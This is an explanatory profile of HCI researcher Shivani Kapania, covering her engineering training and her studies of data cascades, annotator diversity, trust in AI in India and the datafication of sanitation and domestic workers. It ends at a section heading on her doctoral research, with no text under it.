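# Shivani Kapania: from Google Research India to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

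## Education, early research and the posts that led to the doctorate

Shivani Kapania is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies the people who make data for AI systems and the people affected by those systems' decisions. She worked at Google Research in Bangalore from 2020 to 2023 and began a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in August 2023.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use and build computer systems and how those systems affect them. It draws on computer science, psychology and design, and many of its researchers borrow methods from sociology and anthropology. Its main annual conference is CHI, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs. A CHI paper counts as a full publication, much as a journal article does in other fields.

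Most AI systems learn from examples that people have to collect, label, clean and check. HCI researchers call this labour data work. The people who label the examples are called annotators. One might spend a day marking which comments on a website are abusive, another drawing boxes around cars in photographs. Their labels are often judgements, and two careful people can judge the same comment differently, but a label looks like a plain fact once it is in a dataset. Much of Kapania's later research starts from this difficulty.

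She usually uses semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on what the participant says. The research team then reads the transcripts, marks passages with short descriptive codes and groups the codes into themes. These interviews are good for learning why people do what they do, and they can bring out answers that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. The samples are usually small and seldom random, so a few dozen interviews can show that a practice exists and how it works, but hardly how common it is.

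### An engineer's training

The fullest account of Kapania's early career is a CV she wrote in about 2023. From August 2015 to June 2019 she studied for a Bachelor of Technology in computer science at Bharati Vidyapeeth's College of Engineering, Guru Gobind Singh Indraprastha University, in Delhi. She finished with 9.31 out of 10, first among the 120 students in her department.

Her student projects had little to do with HCI. In the summer of 2018 she interned under Subha Narayan Rath in the Regenerative Medicine Lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad, where she developed a way to tell live lung cancer cells from dead ones in an image, count them and find how they were distributed. That summer she also built a neural network that composed piano music, as a remote intern at Tata Consultancy Services. Her earliest paper listed in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science,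 is a 2018 journal paper on predicting wheat production, with Rachna Jain of her college as first author. In 2019 Kapania and her teammates won first prize in the software edition of the Smart India Hackathon, a national student competition, for an app and website that forecast wind and solar power, hour by hour and a day ahead, so that electricity grid operators could plan their loads.

The last of these engineering projects became her first paper as lead author. *Multi Object Tracking with UAVs using Deep SORT and YOLOv3 RetinaNet Detection* (Kapania, Saini and colleagues, 2020), presented at an ACM workshop in Bangalore that January, describes a program that tracks many moving objects at once in drone video. Pedestrians and cars look tiny from high up, and ordinary detection software misses them. The program therefore runs two detectors on every frame: YOLOv3, which is fast but weak on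 small or crowded objects, and RetinaNet, which handles them better. It discards duplicate detections and adds a description of each object's appearance. It then predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches predictions to new detections by how much their boxes overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover).

On VisDrone 2018, a collection of drone footage from China, the program scored 45.8 for tracking accuracy, a measure that combines missed objects, false detections and "identity switches", in which the software mistakes one object for another. Deep SORT, the tracker the team built on, scored 42.6, and its simpler predecessor SORT scored 40.2. The gain came from finding more objects, with 56,741 misses against 68,060 for Deep SORT. These results support the team's central idea, but there is less support for a second conclusion by Kapania and colleagues,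 that information about appearance reduces identity switches and broken tracks. In their tests SORT, which ignores appearance, made 265 switches and the new program made 802. SORT also missed the most objects of the three, which may have lowered its count, because a tracker can't confuse objects it never found.

### The turn to HCI

From July 2019 to March 2020, Kapania was a research associate under Pushpendra Singh in the Melange Lab at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Delhi. She studied the design of mobile apps for people who read with difficulty or not at all, and how people manage menstrual health while travelling.

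The second subject led to a paper at CSCW, the ACM's conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Ayushi Srivastava, Kapania and Anupriya Tuli were its first three authors and contributed equally, and Singh was the fourth. By then, India's government was delivering payments, health services and licences through smartphone apps, and people who could not read the screen risked losing access to them. Researchers had studied the problem for two decades, but their advice was scattered across dozens of papers. In *Actionable UI Design Guidelines for Smartphone Applications Inclusive of Low-Literate Users*, Srivastava, Kapania and colleagues (2021) aimed to gather this advice into one list that designers could use.

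They searched the ACM's digital library for studies from 2000 to May 2019, got 168 results and kept 53 after two rounds of reading. From these they copied out 241 passages of design advice, coded them and sorted them into themes. The revised list has 13 guidelines. Some would help any user, such as avoiding jargon and keeping screens uncluttered. Others depend on knowing the people concerned. Many people who cannot read words are comfortable with numbers, so an app can use digits. They can get lost in long nested menus. They may also misread icons. In one earlier study, users mistook musical notes, meant to represent a radio, for birds. Because people with low literacy often get help from relatives or neighbours, the guidelines include planning for a helper instead of assuming that everyone uses a phone alone.

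To test the list, the team asked 20 people with training in design or HCI to judge a popular app, such as WhatsApp or the government's payment app BHIM, against each guideline. Fourteen found that their app completely failed to follow the guideline on helping the user. Seventeen of 19 thought the list would be useful, though three said it overlapped with general usability advice. Several did not know what "hierarchical navigation" meant, so the team rewrote that guideline.

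None of the 20 evaluators took part as a low-literate user. Eleven were design students, and the median age was 22. Srivastava and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and said the COVID-19 pandemic had limited their methods and recruitment. Their results show that designers can understand the guidelines and find faults with them. They left open whether an app that follows all 13 guidelines is easier to use for someone who cannot read, although the guidelines came from studies of such users.

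The paper matters more to Kapania's career as a change of method. In the drone work, success was a benchmark score, and the people in the footage were objects to detect. The literacy paper has no algorithm; she and her co-authors interpreted by hand what researchers had learned from people who struggle with software. They also included a statement of their positionality, meaning the social position and experience from which a person sees a subject: all four were of Indian origin and trained in computer science, and they knew people with low literacy from daily life, such as household workers, vegetable sellers and rickshaw drivers. Such statements are common in qualitative research but rare in papers on object tracking. Two years after the paper came out, Kapania researched positionality in Berlin.

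### Google Research, 2020 to 2023

Kapania worked at Google Research in Bangalore as a pre-doctoral researcher from May 2020 to May 2023, a year longer than the 24-month term Google later advertised for people starting in 2023. Google described the role as being for people who want research experience before doing a doctorate or deciding whether to do one. Analytics India Magazine reported in *Google Just Released A Pre-Doctoral Machine Learning Researcher Job In India* that it suited people who had just finished, or were about to finish, a bachelor's degree in technology. The duties included working with research mentors to shape projects, according to a copy of the advertisement on the careers site Prosple.

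Kapania's CV lists her team in this post as "Responsible AI & Human-Centered Technology". Responsible AI is the usual name for work on making AI systems fair, safe and accountable. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile, *Shivani Kapania*, places her at Google Research India and lists the team as Technology, AI, Society and Culture.

Her three advisors were Nithya Sambasivan, Ding Wang and Alex Taylor. Sambasivan, an HCI researcher, works on technology in the Global South, particularly on what fairness in AI means outside the West. Wang, also in HCI, studies data annotation and the working lives of annotators. Taylor, a sociologist then at City, University of London, studies how people and digital technologies shape each other.

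At Google, Kapania worked with all three advisors on how AI practitioners handle data and choose annotators, and with Sambasivan on how people in India regard AI and how it records them. The research on AI practitioners earned a Best Paper Award at CHI in 2021, for a study that Sambasivan led, and an honourable mention there in 2023, for one that Kapania led. She also did less visible work, helping the company's health team produce a dataset of food images and reviewing the literature on human computation, in which people carry out small tasks as part of a computer process. The review led to a template for writing task instructions and a questionnaire on how usable a task is. By her own account, teams across Google used both widely.

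### The PAIR Guidebook

Some of this research reached product designers through People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google team that studies the human side of AI and makes tools for designers. In 2019 PAIR published the *People + AI Guidebook*, a free manual for designing products with AI. It revised the guidebook in May 2021, drawing on academic research, outside experts and the insights of over a hundred Google employees. The new edition emphasized data practices and "calibrated" trust (users trusting a product as much as it deserves and no more), according to Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, and these were also Kapania's two lines of research.

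In her CV, Kapania lists a contribution to the data chapter of this second version and three workshops that she led from the Guidebook, for start-ups in Google's accelerator programmes in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa and for 91springboard, an Indian provider of shared offices. According to Google PAIR's *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide*, such workshops last from an hour to two days. She was also linked to PAIR through Gabe Clapper, a staff designer there who co-authored her 2022 study of trust in AI, but neither Kapania nor the Weizenbaum Institute gives PAIR as her team. PAIR names no authors for the data chapter, so outsiders cannot tell which passages are hers.

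Google PAIR's chapter *Data Collection + Evaluation* clearly draws on the research. It begins with the observation that companies put more time and money into models than into the quality of data. PAIR calls the delayed damage that follows "data cascades", a term that is also in the title of the prize-winning 2021 paper. The chapter's example is an imaginary app that tells users whether a plant is safe to touch or eat. Its makers train it mostly on pictures of North American plants, because a labelled set is available, and discover the mistake only after release, when users in South America report errors.

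PAIR then turns to annotators, whom it calls labelers. It advises teams to check whether their labelers resemble their users, for example by considering whether Americans should label pictures of Indian food. It also advises them to try out a task on a few people first, to let labelers mark an item as "unsure", and to treat disagreement between labelers as information. For labelers who work on phones, it recommends less text, more images and audio, clear icons and local languages, which is close to the advice in the literacy paper. At the start of the chapter, PAIR also asks whether a team treats its data workers fairly. However, most of the advice is meant to improve the labels, and a company could follow nearly all of it without considering labelers' pay.

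### Berlin, summer 2023

Kapania's next post, from 1 June to 31 July 2023, was a research fellowship in the Data, Algorithmic Systems and Ethics group at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society. Her advisor was Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who studies data work, including annotation, and the power that clients hold over the people who do it.

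The project examined how the design of an annotation task could take account of annotators' positionality, and how this would affect the data and the models trained on it. For example, annotators might have to judge whether a joke about a religious minority is offensive. Members of that minority may see an insult that others miss. If the task allows only yes or no and the company keeps the majority's answer, their knowledge is lost from the dataset and the model never learns it. A different design could let annotators give reasons, or keep a record of the disagreement. The Weizenbaum Institute described the work's two aims as justice for data workers and showing practitioners that thoughtful task design can also produce better knowledge. The second aim is shrewder, because a company unmoved by the first may still want better data.

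Two months was a short time to study this question, and dblp, whose records run to November 2025, lists no paper by Kapania devoted to it. She and Miceli did co-author a 2025 paper on the expertise of content moderators, with Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir as lead author. By then Kapania was in the second year of her doctorate.

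## How AI practitioners handle data and choose annotators

Kapania's CV lists the Berlin fellowship and two studies from her years at Google under the heading "Examining practices of data production". In the first study, she and her colleagues looked at what goes wrong when AI developers neglect their data, and in the second, at how developers choose the people who label it.

### Data cascades

Nithya Sambasivan led the first study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). She, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI for what the paper calls high-stakes uses, where a mistake can harm living beings. They held the interviews by video between May and July 2020, Kapania's first months at the company, and each lasted about 75 minutes. Twenty-three interviewees worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in Africa, mostly in Nigeria.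 Nineteen worked on health problems such as cancer diagnosis and maternal health, ten on food and farming, seven on the environment, seven on credit and insurance, and the rest in areas such as road safety and wildlife protection. All were technical leads, founders or developers, and 28 came from start-ups.

The team used "data cascade" to mean a chain of harms that starts with a problem in the data and compounds over time. The problem usually starts when people collect or label the data, and developers usually don't notice it until the system is in testing or in use. They miss it because their usual measures, such as accuracy, evaluate the whole system and are of little use for judging the data. Of the interviewees, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

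Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| Source of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A messy, changing physical world | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

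The most common type of cascade begins with data that is too clean. Developers train a model on images or sensor readings from controlled conditions, then deploy it in places with weather, dirt and worn equipment. For a road safety team in India, a slight movement of a camera could stop the system from detecting traffic violations. A healthcare developer warned that a drop of oil could blur an image enough for a model to wrongly detect cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. Some teams abandoned their projects, and some systems harmed the people they were meant to help.

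In the second type, developers decide what data means in a field they do not know. One interviewee's model learned from insurers' past claims decisions, 10 to 15% of which were wrong by the interviewee's estimate. Teams tended to consult experts only after a model performed worse than expected, and then had to relabel their data or collect more.

The people who collect the data often gain nothing from it, which creates conflicting rewards. Nurses, patrollers and farmers did this work on top of their ordinary jobs, without adequate pay. One wildlife researcher's partners often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless for the model. A community health worker in India told a start-up founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or not. Some field workers invented data. In a few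 cases, higher pay led people to collect too much of one kind of data. Developers discovered these problems well into deployment, and some had to find another source of data or give up.

The fourth type comes from missing records about the data. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its structure without understanding the context. Teams mostly found such faults by chance, while looking through examples by hand, and often had to throw the data away. But an aquaculture team working in a Nordic ocean had recorded the time of a lunch break in its detailed field notes, and this helped the team trace a fault and save a large part of its dataset.

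Conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 interviewees in Africa but only two of the 16 in the United States. The groups are small, but the gap may exist because the Americans could mostly reuse existing sources such as satellite images, while most of the others had to collect data from scratch with local partners.

### How one cascade unfolded

One project in India aimed to predict where poachers would strike. Its developers trained a model on records of earlier poaching, unaware that the records omitted most attacks.

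Ordinary testing does little to reveal a gap like this. A developer usually sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest and checks its predictions against the part set aside. If most attacks are missing from the dataset, they are missing from that part too, and the model can still score well.

After the model was released, the patrollers disputed the locations it predicted, and the developers then worked with them and learned about the gap. By then the model was already a danger, because the patrollers were short of resources and extra patrols in the wrong places could have pushed poaching elsewhere. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and give no count of animals lost.

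### What the 92% figure means

The 92% figure is the share of the 53 people interviewed who, by the researchers' reading of the transcripts, described a project that bad data had damaged. In their abstract, Sambasivan and colleagues call this the "prevalence" of cascades, which makes it sound like a rate for AI projects in general. They recruited through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and asked at length about data quality and its effects. Most people with several years in AI can probably remember such a project. The team interviewed no developers of low-stakes products, so the results can't show that the problem is worse in high-stakes work.

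The range of the stories is better evidence, because people in fields as different as landslide detection and lending described the same early neglect of data and late discovery of problems.

The people who collected the data, such as nurses and patrollers, appear only in developers' accounts, and pandemic travel restrictions kept the researchers from watching anyone at work. One developer complained that doctors had cut short more than a quarter of their recordings, making them useless for AI, but the doctors might have said that they were looking after their patients.

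### Incentives and remedies

Sambasivan and colleagues blame incentives more than individual carelessness. The paper's title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. New models bring publications, citations and jobs, while careful data collection is slow, hard to track and rarely rewarded. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for good data, so some developers tuned their models to look impressive in demonstrations. University courses relied on small, clean datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect their own data, and many admitted they were unprepared for it.

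The authors want conferences to treat research on data as mainstream and require documentation of where datasets came from. They want employers to count data work in promotions, universities to teach it, and AI teams to share the rewards with field partners, for example through joint publications. They also call for measures of "goodness-of-data", which would show how faithfully a dataset represents its subject before anyone trains a model on it.

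The researchers give more ordinary advice for a single project. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work at every step, worked closely with experts in the field, kept clear records and monitored incoming data. Those habits probably help, but the researchers acknowledge that avoiding cascades also takes money, time and access to experts, and the more careful teams may simply have had more of all three.

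### Influence and later evidence

The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI in 2021, which Kapania says went to the top 1% of submissions. That year NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, created a separate track for papers on datasets and on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) opened *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* with the sentence "There are no good models without good data", citing the cascades paper. They wrote that NeurIPS had been accepting fewer than five papers proposing new datasets a year, partly because its reviewing rules suited papers on algorithms better. The new track required authors to explain how they had collected their data, how others should use it ethically and how they would maintain it.

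The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, as Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. Since 2022 its papers have appeared in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. The citation shows that the organisers found the cascades paper's argument useful, but it does not prove that the paper caused the change, since they had their own complaints about the conference's incentives.

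In *doing the data work* (2021), Scale AI called the paper the first it had come across that tried to quantify the effects of bad data. Scale AI sells data labelling, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper is based on 53 interviews, which support claims about quantities less well than other kinds of claims.

More recent interviews suggest that good habits will not prevent every cascade. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. More than half worked on cars or other safety-critical AI. As in 2021, early defects in data later caused faulty behaviour, but practitioners now described this in mature engineering teams too. The most severe car crashes destroy the equipment that records the data, so one interviewee's team could study 10,000 crashes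 and wrongly believe it understood them. By the interviewee's estimate, the team was missing the most important tenth of crashes, which accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. An expert on crashes might have spotted the gap sooner, but more care with the data would not have kept the equipment from being destroyed.

Some of the other faults were new. Engineers who could not check every label by hand used a model to flag suspicious ones, but that model had learned from similar labels and missed the same kinds of errors. In another case the fault was in a coding agent's memory rather than a dataset. The agent, a program that writes software with little supervision, behaved strangely until someone cleared the corrupted memory. The study adds to the known ways a cascade can begin, but because Gopinath and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, it cannot show how many projects have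 one.

### Annotator diversity

One interviewee in the cascades study asked how anyone can tell whether an insurer's recorded decision on a claim is accurate. Better record-keeping could not solve this problem, because two people can disagree over whether the insurer should accept the claim.

Kapania, Taylor and Wang studied this kind of disagreement in *A hunt for the Snark*, which earned an honourable mention at CHI in 2023. Kapania was lead author. The paper examines annotator diversity, meaning the differences in background and experience among the people who label data. The team held 16 semi-structured interviews and surveyed 44 AI practitioners.

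The practitioners had nuanced ideas of what annotator diversity meant, but they rarely designed datasets with it in mind. Some of their reasons were practical, such as not being able to see how annotators were hired. They also struggled to work out how diversity should enter the process. Many treated it as a form of bias and saw disagreement between annotators as variability to correct by technical means, or as a sign of poor work.

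Kapania and colleagues trace this resistance to a belief that data is neutral and objective. On this view, a competent annotator simply records the facts, so it does not matter who the annotator is, and when two annotators disagree, one has made a mistake. This is reasonable for counting cars in a photograph, but not for judging whether a comment is abusive. Removing annotators' differences from such labels usually leaves the view of the largest group rather than a neutral one.

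The sample is too small to show how many AI teams think this way. Practitioners were also explaining their own inaction. Their limited knowledge of how annotators were hired may have kept them from acting, or they may not have asked.

Firmer evidence shows that the choice of annotators affects results. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. In one experiment it cites, changing the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. According to the review, quality control can hide the problem because companies often judge annotation by how much the annotators agree, and a manager can raise that score by dropping those who dissent.

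Kapania and Wang helped write the review, so it does not independently support their earlier paper. It also draws more heavily on their own field, with 108 papers from CHI but only 18 from NeurIPS, where the team applied a stricter filter. It therefore includes less work by researchers who treat disagreement as an engineering problem.

### Telling errors from opinions

Those researchers are right that some disagreement is error, since annotators get distracted, misread instructions or label in bad faith. The 2025 paper *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* separates disagreement by its cause. It calls variation from inattention or unclear instructions "noise" that researchers should reduce, and variation from personal beliefs and experience "signal" that they should keep and study.

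*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model meant to filter out annotators' mistakes while preserving systematic differences between groups. Earlier models of annotators' competence treat the consensus as correct, so they rate a minority that consistently sees things differently as incompetent. To use the newer model, however, a team has to know something about its annotators, which is difficult for practitioners who can't see how they are hired.

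Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raise a moral objection in *Subjective Isms?*. They accept that every annotator's view can be valid in tasks such as judging a text's sentiment. But they think it is dangerous to treat hate speech the same way, because a racist's opinion of what counts as racism would have the same standing as anyone else's. Kapania and her co-authors can answer that valuing annotators' experience does not mean weighting every opinion equally. Somebody would then have to decide which differences belong in the dataset, which is as much a moral decision as a technical one.

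Whether annotators should agree also depends on what the labels are for. A company that wants a model to enforce a written policy needs annotators to apply the policy in the same way, but if it wants to know what different people find offensive, it needs labels that record where they disagree. If it collects labels without choosing between these aims, they are likely to be unsuitable for both.

### The annotators' side

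Like the cascades study, *A hunt for the Snark* relies on what practitioners say, and they see little of the annotators' working day. Taylor and Wang helped to fill this gap in a study that Srravya Chandhiramowuli led. Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours at two Indian centres that label data for outside clients, and talked to 30 annotators as well as their team leads and managers (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

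One team of nearly 100 people supported shops without cashiers, correcting customers' bills when the AI failed. The client decided each week how many people it wanted on each shift. It needed the most annotators at night, when shops in North America were busy. Managers reported the number of finished tasks to the client every day, and hourly targets and average handling times shaped how people thought about the work.

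Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that this constant counting lets clients control what qualifies as good work and leaves annotators little discretion. If so, hiring a more diverse group will not be enough. Munir and colleagues cite research on annotators in the Global South who suppressed their own views and guessed what the client wanted, for fear of losing their pay. Annotators who do this could produce uniform labels however diverse their backgrounds.

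Another approach is to ask annotators about their judgements. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) invited crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shaped their labels. This could reveal more than a form that records age, gender and nationality. But it takes time, and in a centre with hourly targets the client would have to agree to pay for that time.

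## How people in India trust AI and are recorded by it

The studies of data cascades and annotators were about people who build AI. Between February 2021 and May 2022, Kapania also worked with Sambasivan on two studies of people affected by its decisions. In one, technology users in India described how they regarded AI. In the other, sanitation and domestic workers described what happened when employers, lenders and government offices kept digital records of them. Kapania's CV lists both under one project on "calibrating trust".

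### AI authority

Most earlier research on how people respond to AI came from communities that are sceptical of it. In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) studied India, where people see AI as something to aspire to. Kapania led the study, which drew on 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people. Of those surveyed, 79.2% indicated that they would accept decisions made by AI.

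The team called its finding "AI authority", the legitimized power of AI to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Well-founded trust rests on such evidence, as when someone follows a navigation app because it has found the right road for years. Someone who follows a medical app's advice simply because it comes from an AI lacks that evidence.

Kapania and colleagues describe four attitudes that show this authority and leave users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Suppose a woman applies for a loan through an app, which turns her down. She doesn't know how often the app is right or what information it used. If she has faith in AI, she takes the refusal as a fair judgement of her finances. If she suspects a mistake, she may forgive the app or blame herself for filling in the form badly. If the app later offers her a smaller loan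 on worse terms, she may be grateful to get anything. In each case, she doesn't ask for evidence or complain to the lender.

A lender that judged this app by complaints, or by how many users accepted its decisions, would think it was doing well. This helps explain why the researchers want developers to reconsider how they measure success. They also call for "calibrating" AI authority, so that a system has no more influence than its abilities justify, and for rethinking the usual methods of responsible AI, many of which depend on users having doubts. An appeal button is of little use to a woman who thinks the refusal was her own fault, so the lender would have to look for wrongful refusals itself.

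The 79.2% figure alone does not establish AI authority. People may accept a machine's decision because the human alternative is slow, corrupt or prejudiced, which can be a sensible choice even if the machine is mediocre. Accepting a decision in a survey also has no consequences for the respondent. The claim that people accept AI without good evidence therefore depends more on the interviews. All the participants were in India, so the study alone cannot show that Indians are more accepting of AI than people elsewhere.

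### Surveys since ChatGPT

The 2022 result from Kapania and her co-authors is best read as a record of an earlier period. They did the research before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few participants could have had much experience of talking to an AI that answers almost any question. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 rounds and have changed little since.

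Later surveys still find a lot of trust in India. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), with research led by the University of Melbourne, surveyed online panels in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This supports the idea that findings from sceptical countries may not apply to India. Daily Excelsior's *India leads global peers in AI trust* reported that 76% of Indian respondents were confident in AI, but 78% were also concerned about negative outcomes.

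The question closest to AI authority is in the Indian part of the 2026 survey, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people online. Of those interviewed, 63% said they fully trusted AI to deliver without needing to verify the output, and 80% said they trusted it not to discriminate. Ipsos put these results under the heading "Trust, but Verify" and concluded that many users treat AI as a helpful assistant and check its work. But if people answered accurately, the 63% figure means that most of them see no need to check.

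None of these surveys repeats the 2022 question, so they cannot show whether AI authority has grown or shrunk. The 79.2% figure is for accepting a decision about oneself, and the 63% figure is for trusting an output without verifying it. A person could easily do one and not the other, so the lower figure does not mean that acceptance has fallen.

They also reached different people. Everyone in Ipsos' Indian sample belonged to NCCS A, the top tier of a scheme market researchers use to rank Indian households by education and possessions. The Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of Indian adults face to face in early 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that only 14% of them had heard or read a lot about AI, and fewer than half had heard or read at least a little.

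Nearly 80% of Ipsos' affluent online respondents were excited about AI. In the Pew survey, 16% of Indian adults were more excited than concerned, 19% were more concerned, 39% felt both equally, and about a quarter gave no answer. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since Ipsos' respondents could be both excited and anxious, but who was surveyed probably matters a good deal too. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indian adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, though most of them knew little or nothing about the technology.

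### Sanitation and domestic workers

People who have barely heard of AI can still depend on the records that automated systems use. Researchers use the term datafication for turning people's work and lives into such records, which others use to make decisions about them. Azhagu Meena S P, then an intern at Google Research, led a study of datafication, *Inheriting Discrimination* (S P, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2022), with Kapania as third author. The researchers interviewed 14 sanitation workers, 11 domestic workers and seven community leaders in Bangalore and Madurai, two cities in southern India.

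All but one of the 25 workers were women. The sanitation workers swept roads, cleaned septic tanks and handled sewage, and the domestic workers cooked, cleaned and cared for people in private homes. In India these jobs are tied to caste, a system of ranked groups into which people are born. Most people who do them come from the lowest-ranked castes, often because their birth leaves them little choice, and their supervisors and employers come from higher castes. The workers' terms of employment are often only verbal, and those who complain risk losing their jobs.

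S P and colleagues argue that the new systems inherited three features from the institutions that used them. The burden of getting recorded fell on workers. The systems favoured whatever was easy to count. They also let supervisors see what workers did but showed workers little of what supervisors did. Discrimination could enter a record in any of these ways, even if nobody recorded a worker's caste.

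Attendance is the plainest example. Most of the sanitation workers had to give a fingerprint when they started and finished work, but there was only one machine for every three wards. Most walked two or three kilometres a day to reach it or paid for transport. A few spent as much as 40 rupees a day, 8% of their income. Some borrowed money in the morning from lenders who charged 10% interest a day. A few who were available to work stayed at home when they were short of cash, and an attendance record would show only that they were absent.

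Supervisors also decided when the machine was on. One worker's supervisor shut it down at 6:31 for a shift that began at 6:30 and marked anyone who arrived later absent. On other days, some supervisors allowed ten minutes' grace. The resulting data therefore depended partly on a supervisor's mood, even though it looked exact.

The machine counted hours because they are easy to count. One worker said that demanding eight hours from people who clean drains was "a crime on top of an already existing crime", because they struggle to breathe in them. Almost all the participants wanted their employers to judge the quality of the work instead, which would have let fast workers finish early and take other paid jobs. But judging quality takes discretion, and a supervisor who closes the register on a whim might judge quality just as unfairly.

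Other records left out the conditions of the work. Supervisors asked for photographs of completed tasks, which some workers thought helped build trust. A community leader pointed out that the photographs could not show that the employer had stopped recruiting in 2013, leaving fewer and fewer people to do all the work. Some supervisors lent workers money at high interest and then called on them for extra tasks without pay. Those tasks were never recorded, and supervisors threatened to enter false attendance data for anyone who resisted. Security cameras filmed domestic workers entering and leaving apartment buildings, but the workers could not get the footage when they needed to prove that an employer owed them for extra work.

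### Loans and welfare

Few of the workers earned enough to borrow from a bank, so they formed groups of ten to twenty and borrowed from microfinance institutions, which lend small sums to poor people. In one group the leader borrowed in the group's name without telling the members and ran off. The group could not repay, and the lender blacklisted every member, including those who had paid their share on time. According to the workers, the lenders' risk-assessment tools blocked accounts after a default, whatever the cause, and blacklisted applicants from places where many people had defaulted.

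Some credit histories were false because of fraud. One sanitation worker said bank officers approached people from her community about interest-free government loans meant for them. The officers took out loans in these people's names, gave each person 25,000 rupees and kept the rest. When the officers did not repay, the bank blocked the workers' accounts. A credit-scoring program could give the victims of such fraud low scores even if it processed their records correctly.

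Welfare offices missed people who were not in their records. The government increasingly uses automated rules to find eligible people in its existing registers, so someone missing from them can look ineligible. To register, workers needed identity papers and proof of address, and had to make repeated visits that could each cost them a day's pay, so many did not try. One domestic worker ruined her phone by dropping it into a pot of hot curry and could not afford another. She lost a monthly payment of 1,000 rupees for poor women because the scheme required a unique phone number, even though she had a ration card and a national identity (Aadhaar) number.

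The worst case involved accurate camera footage. A community leader told the researchers that a sanitation worker had come to work on a holiday and passed a camera outside an officer's house, from which jewels had gone missing. The footage showed only that he had been there, but the police treated it as grounds for suspicion, beat him over several days and threatened to kill his family. He later killed himself. Another participant said that nobody would act against the police officer in charge, because he belonged to the same caste as a powerful politician.

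### What the interviews can support

Much of this harm could have happened without computers, since police violence, fraud and extortionate lending are all older than credit scores. S P and colleagues accept that the greatest harm may come from society's own problems as well as from biased data or algorithms, but conclude that the new systems increased oppression. The interviews support this conclusion best where a system created a burden of its own, such as the daily trip to the fingerprint machine. In the other cases, a comparison with similar workers outside the system would help show how much worse it made things.

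Neither the researchers nor the workers opposed all digital records. During the pandemic, a phone-based attendance system saved sanitation workers a trip and money. Some workers wanted their wages paid directly into their bank accounts so that nobody could skim them. One domestic worker wanted an automatic record of her jobs and pay to show her husband, who had become suspicious when she brought home extra money. The paper also proposes monitoring employers to check whether they supply basic protection such as gloves and shoes. Before anyone introduces such a system, the researchers want a community-run legal support service to help agree minimum standards that people at the top would have to follow.

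Neither study represents India as a whole. The participants in the AI authority study already used technology. The datafication study recruited people in two southern cities through charities, community members and S P's own contacts, some of whom had known S P since childhood. Those ties probably helped workers speak openly, but they also shaped who took part. The researchers held the interviews by phone because of the pandemic, and most of the researchers came from privileged classes or castes. They acknowledged that they may have missed some of what the workers meant as a result.

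The difference between the two groups matters for AI authority, because accepting a decision is less risky for someone who would be harmed less by a wrongful refusal. The sanitation workers lost their early enthusiasm for face recognition. When their employer introduced it to mark attendance, they washed and powdered their faces to look good for the camera. It then failed to recognise some of them from one day to the next, including people whose faces had swollen after injuries at work. S P and colleagues blame unrepresentative training data, but they also say it is unclear how the systems were trained, so a poor camera or bad light may have been at fault.

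These workers could tell the system was wrong without technical knowledge, because they knew they had come to work. Someone refused a loan by an app can't check the decision this way, so AI authority may last longest where mistakes are hardest to see. The workers could also protest together, and after several protests the supervisors let them sign a paper register whenever the camera failed. They still had to try the camera first, and some signed the register even when the camera had recognised them, to be safe.

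## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon: simulated participants, synthetic data and data work in Kenya

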